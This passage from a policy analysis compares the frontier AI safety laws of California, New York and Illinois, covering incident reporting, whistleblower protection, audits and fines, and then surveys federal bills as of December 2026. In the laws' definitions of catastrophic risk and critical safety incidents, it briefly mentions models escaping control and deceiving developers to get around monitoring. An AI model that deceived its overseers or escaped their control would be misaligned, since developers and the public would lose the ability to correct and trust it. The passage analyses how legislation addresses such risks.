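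For people focused on extreme risk, security matters mainly because other measures depend on it. An auditor can find a dangerous capability and a regulator can order the developer to stop, but neither can control a stolen copy of the model. The 2024 respondents rated each measure separately, so the scores don't reflect how much the other safeguards depend on security.

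## What the top-ranked measures became in law

Between September 2025 and July 2026, California, New York and Illinois each adopted a frontier AI law. Together the laws cover audits, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, the three measures the 2024 panel chose most often. Legislators had to settle details that a survey can leave open, such as who must report, what counts as an incident and what an auditor may see. The laws therefore show how strong a version of each measure could pass.

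### California's two attempts

California's first bill, SB 1047, was much stricter than the state's current law. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators, says SB 1047 would have required developers to adopt safety protocols before training a model, assess its risks, install a way to shut it down and submit to third-party audits. The bill would also have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, and created a state board to oversee developers. Developers would have had 72 hours to report an incident, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*.

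California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He agreed that the problem was urgent but wanted rules that were based on empirical evidence and could change with the technology. He then convened a group of experts, whose June 2025 report recommended transparency about safety practices, incident reporting and stronger whistleblower protection.

Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 1047, used that report as the basis for its successor, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. The law does not require audits or a shutdown mechanism, create an oversight board, or ban the release of dangerous models. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) nonetheless calls it the first frontier AI safety law in the United States.

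Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it, or risk a fine. But the developer chooses its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities and its own precautions, and can change them if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law makes a company's promises enforceable but sets no minimum for them. The outside thresholds that the 2024 panel rated would have set such a minimum.

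The bill's supporters presented this as an advantage. The Secure AI Project, a sponsor, argued in a joint letter that the bill's requirements were "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing".

### Three laws from one template

New York and Illinois copied most of California's definitions, New York in the final version of its RAISE Act (New York State Senate, *Senate Bill 8828*, 2026) and Illinois in SB 315 (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*). All three laws apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. The heaviest duties fall on "large" frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the year before.

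| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but safety frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Whistleblower protection | For staff who work on risk | None | For staff who work on risk |
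| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The laws are about catastrophic risk, which they define as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert help with a weapon, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control. It excludes harm from a biased hiring tool, however many people are affected.

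The fines are small for companies of this size. For a developer just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2 percent of its annual revenue. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but these fines apply only to large developers.

### Incident reporting without most near misses

The difference between 15 days and 72 hours matters less than the definition of an incident. All three laws require developers to report the same four kinds of "critical safety incident":

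- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe

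Only the last of these covers near misses. If a foreign intelligence service copied a model's weights and nobody had yet been hurt, none of the three laws would require the developer to report the theft. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 probably would have (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI safety and education act*, 2025). It covered stolen weights, unauthorised use and critical failures of safeguards whenever there was demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of serious harm.

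The incident reporting that experts rated so highly was broader than what the state laws require. Between them, the surveys covered near misses and security threats, and reports to other developers as well as to governments. Reporting under the state laws mostly starts after someone has been hurt. The reports go to a government office and are exempt from public records requests. The office can pass them to other parts of government, but other developers may learn of them only from an annual summary that leaves out names.

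New York and Illinois set stricter deadlines for reporting incidents than California, which gives developers 15 days from when they discover an incident. Both states adopted the 72-hour deadline that California had abandoned with SB 1047, and the 72 hours start once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. The EU's AI Act also requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents.

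### Whistleblower protection for a small group

In California and Illinois, the new whistleblower protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who finds a danger while working on something else has to rely on general whistleblower law. New York's RAISE Act, as first introduced (*A. 6453*), would have protected all employees, including company officers, as well as contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on these risks. The final law has no whistleblower section.

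A protected employee can report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to state or federal authorities, or to a manager or colleague with the power to deal with it. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give the person who used it monthly updates on the investigation. But the new sections do not protect disclosures to journalists or the public. The two laws ban only contracts that prevent protected reports, so a company could still use a contract to stop departing staff from criticising it in public. The measure in the 2024 survey would have ended that practice.

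California's protection is easier to enforce than Illinois's. In California, an employee who suffers retaliation can ask a court for a temporary order, and the court can make the company pay the employee's legal fees if the employee wins. Once the employee shows that the report contributed to the retaliation, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report.

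Illinois copied the ban on retaliation but not these remedies. Retaliation is not among the violations that can lead to a fine, and the law does not give individuals a right to sue. An employee fired for reporting a danger would probably have to sue under the state's general Whistleblower Act. A table of state laws would show whistleblower protection in both states, but the Illinois version adds little to what a fired employee can do.

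### An audit of the developer's promises

Illinois is the only one of the three states to require independent audits (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). From 2028, a large developer must hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it has complied with the law's rules on safety frameworks and disclosures. The auditor must have access to expertise in frontier model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the audit's result, but the developer still chooses and pays the auditor.

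The Illinois audit is very different from the audits that experts rated highly, which examined the model itself before its release. The Illinois auditor examines the company's documents and internal controls, and does not have to test a model. The audit takes place once a year, so a developer could release a model months before an auditor looks at how it decided to release it.

Illinois therefore enacted something closer to the governance audit in the 2023 survey, which was much less popular than the model audit.

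A compliance audit can still be useful. If a company has promised to test whether each model can help with bioweapons, the auditor can find out whether it ran the tests. But if the company promised only weak tests and ran them, the auditor would have to report that it had complied. The framework has to describe the company's approach to ten topics, including security and the use of outside evaluators, but the law sets no standard for how good each approach must be.

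The developer can also stop auditors from taking notes or removing documents if it considers this necessary for reasons such as security or trade secrets. It must publish the audit report within 30 days, but it can redact sensitive passages first, and the copy it gives state officials can have redactions too. New York's original bill would have given the attorney general an unredacted copy on request.

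California and New York require much less. A large developer there must explain its approach to using outside assessors and, for each new frontier model, disclose how much they were involved. It could comply by reporting that no outside assessor had examined the model.

### What New York removed

The three versions of the RAISE Act show how far a bill can change while keeping its name:

| | As introduced | As passed in June 2025 | Final version, March 2026 |
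|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on releasing models with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Yes | Yes | No |
| Annual independent audit | Yes | No | No |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | No |
| Reports of incidents that have not yet hurt anyone | Several kinds | Several kinds | Only some deception by models |
| Maximum fine, first violation | 5% of training costs | $10 million | $1 million |
| Maximum fine, later violations | 15% of training costs | $30 million | $3 million |

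For a developer that had spent $1 billion on computing power to train its frontier models, the maximum fine for a first violation fell from $50 million to $10 million and then to $1 million.

The texts don't show who asked legislators for the cuts. Lobbying may explain some of them, but legislators may also have wanted to match California. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes the final amendment as bringing the law closer to California's, with the 72-hour deadline as a notable exception.

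The final version also created an office in New York's Department of Financial Services to administer the law. Large developers will fund the office, which can consider further reporting requirements. A future official could therefore restore some of the disclosures that the legislature removed, although probably not the ban on release.

New York and Illinois also bar large developers from operating a frontier model in the state unless they have filed a statement identifying their owners and contacts. This resembles the registration of large training runs, one of the least popular practices in the 2023 survey, but it registers the company instead of the run, so a government won't learn from it that a more powerful model is on the way.

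### Who supported and opposed the state laws

The committee's analysis of SB 53 lists 48 supporters and eight opponents as of 9 September 2025. The supporters include the Future of Life Institute and other groups focused on extreme risk, as well as trade unions, Oakland Privacy, Common Sense Media and the University of California. All eight opponents are business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Business Software Alliance. Neither list includes the national security think tanks, the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights or the large frontier developers, although Anthropic had publicly endorsed the bill that month.

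The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, argued that the definition of catastrophic risk was vague, that planning for every conceivable misuse was impractical, and that detailed disclosures could help malicious actors and competitors. It also objected to defining frontier models by a $100 million computing cost. The final law instead uses the number of computing operations and the developer's revenue, but the trade groups on the list still opposed the bill.

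The votes suggest that support narrowed as the bill grew. The California Senate passed an early version by 37 votes to none in May 2025. The Assembly then added the safety frameworks, transparency reports and incident reporting. The Senate approved the amended bill by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Whistleblower protection was probably already in the version that nobody voted against, because the analysis does not list it among the Assembly's additions.

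Illinois's SB 315 passed more easily, by 110 votes to none in the House and 52 to 5 in the Senate, according to the software company Airia. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI endorsed the framework shared by the three states as the basis for a national standard, an approach the company calls "reverse federalism". Nearly identical state laws are easier for a developer to follow than 50 different ones, so a company could support the framework without caring much about any single measure in it.

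The House vote came 15 months after RAND's panel had rated mandatory audits among the least promising measures. The panel may have been too pessimistic about the states. It may also have been thinking of a more demanding audit than the one Illinois adopted, in which case the vote doesn't contradict its view.

### The federal bills in December 2026

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill with a stronger audit proposal, called the Great American AI Act. According to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, federally licensed auditors would have judged both whether a developer had followed its own framework and whether its precautions against catastrophic risks were adequate. The draft did not require developers to follow the auditors' recommendations, but an aide to Trahan said that a later version would.

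The draft would also have overridden state laws on the development of AI models for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Industry, civil society and labour groups all opposed it, the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reports. Supporters of audits were divided over the draft, even though it required them. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which later published the September letter demanding mandatory audits, opposed it. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework yet proposed but thought that overriding state laws would make it do more harm than good as written. Leicht thought the override was worth accepting because the federal government urgently needed to start building the institutions to govern AI.

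On 23 July, the two representatives introduced the part about frontier models as the FRONTIER Act. It would have set uniform national standards for audits, incident reporting and risk assessment, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Capitol Releases quoted supporters including the Alliance for a Better Future and Fathom, an organisation that wants independent verifiers to compete for work.

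By early December there were three serious proposals, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. They differ mainly in how far the government could go:

| | Backers | Main differences |
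|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Trahan | The least prescriptive, with no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat | A licensing system in which developers need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican | Government evaluators inside AI companies, and liability for harm that models unintentionally cause to others |

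These bills go well beyond the state laws because they would let a government evaluator examine the model itself and let the government act on the result. That makes them closer to the audits that the 2024 panel rated. But industry support for the power to block a release is doubtful. In June, OpenAI wanted mandatory federal evaluations but did not think the evaluators should "approve or block deployments". It may have moved closer to the bills in September, when it called for evaluation "gates". Anthropic's leaked draft would have allowed blocking only in narrow circumstances, and Hashim considered it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

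In its comments on OpenAI's blueprint, the Institute for Security and Technology said that mandatory evaluation before release would be effective only if CAISI, the federal testing centre, had enough staff and tools to keep up with every frontier model. Because there are roughly five frontier developers, the institute thought government assessments could be faster and more independent than a private auditing industry built from scratch. Fathom also wants outsiders to check the developers, but it prefers a private market, which would require a different law.

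The executive branch may get frontier developers to hire external safety auditors before Congress or Illinois does. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body called the SI Force has given developers until 31 December 2026 to hire them. They also say the MONITOR Act would in effect put the administration's current approach to approving models into law. The bills would still matter even if developers met the deadline, because an administration can drop such demands more easily than Congress can repeal a law.

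### What the passage of a law proves

To pass, a bill needs only enough support in one legislature at one time. SB 53 became law over the objections of eight business associations and without the large civil rights coalitions or security think tanks on its list of supporters. The Illinois vote is better evidence of broad support, but it shows agreement among legislators, whose reasons may have differed from those of the organisations that lobbied them.

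The laws that took effect understate how much support stronger rules had among legislators. In 2024, a majority of California's legislators voted for mandatory audits and a ban on unreasonably dangerous releases, but the governor vetoed the bill. New York's legislature voted for a similar ban in 2025.

The laws also provide almost no evidence yet about whether the measures work. California's first annual summary of incidents is due on 1 January 2027, New York's a year later and Illinois's in 2029. A summary with few incidents could mean that developers are careful, that they fail to report, or that the legal definition of an incident excludes most of what goes wrong.

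The effects of Illinois's audit requirement will be especially hard to measure because the same few companies operate in Illinois and in states that don't require audits. If an Illinois audit leads a developer to improve its safety practices, people everywhere will benefit, so comparing states won't isolate the audit's effect. There will also be no group of similar, unaudited companies to compare with the audited developers.
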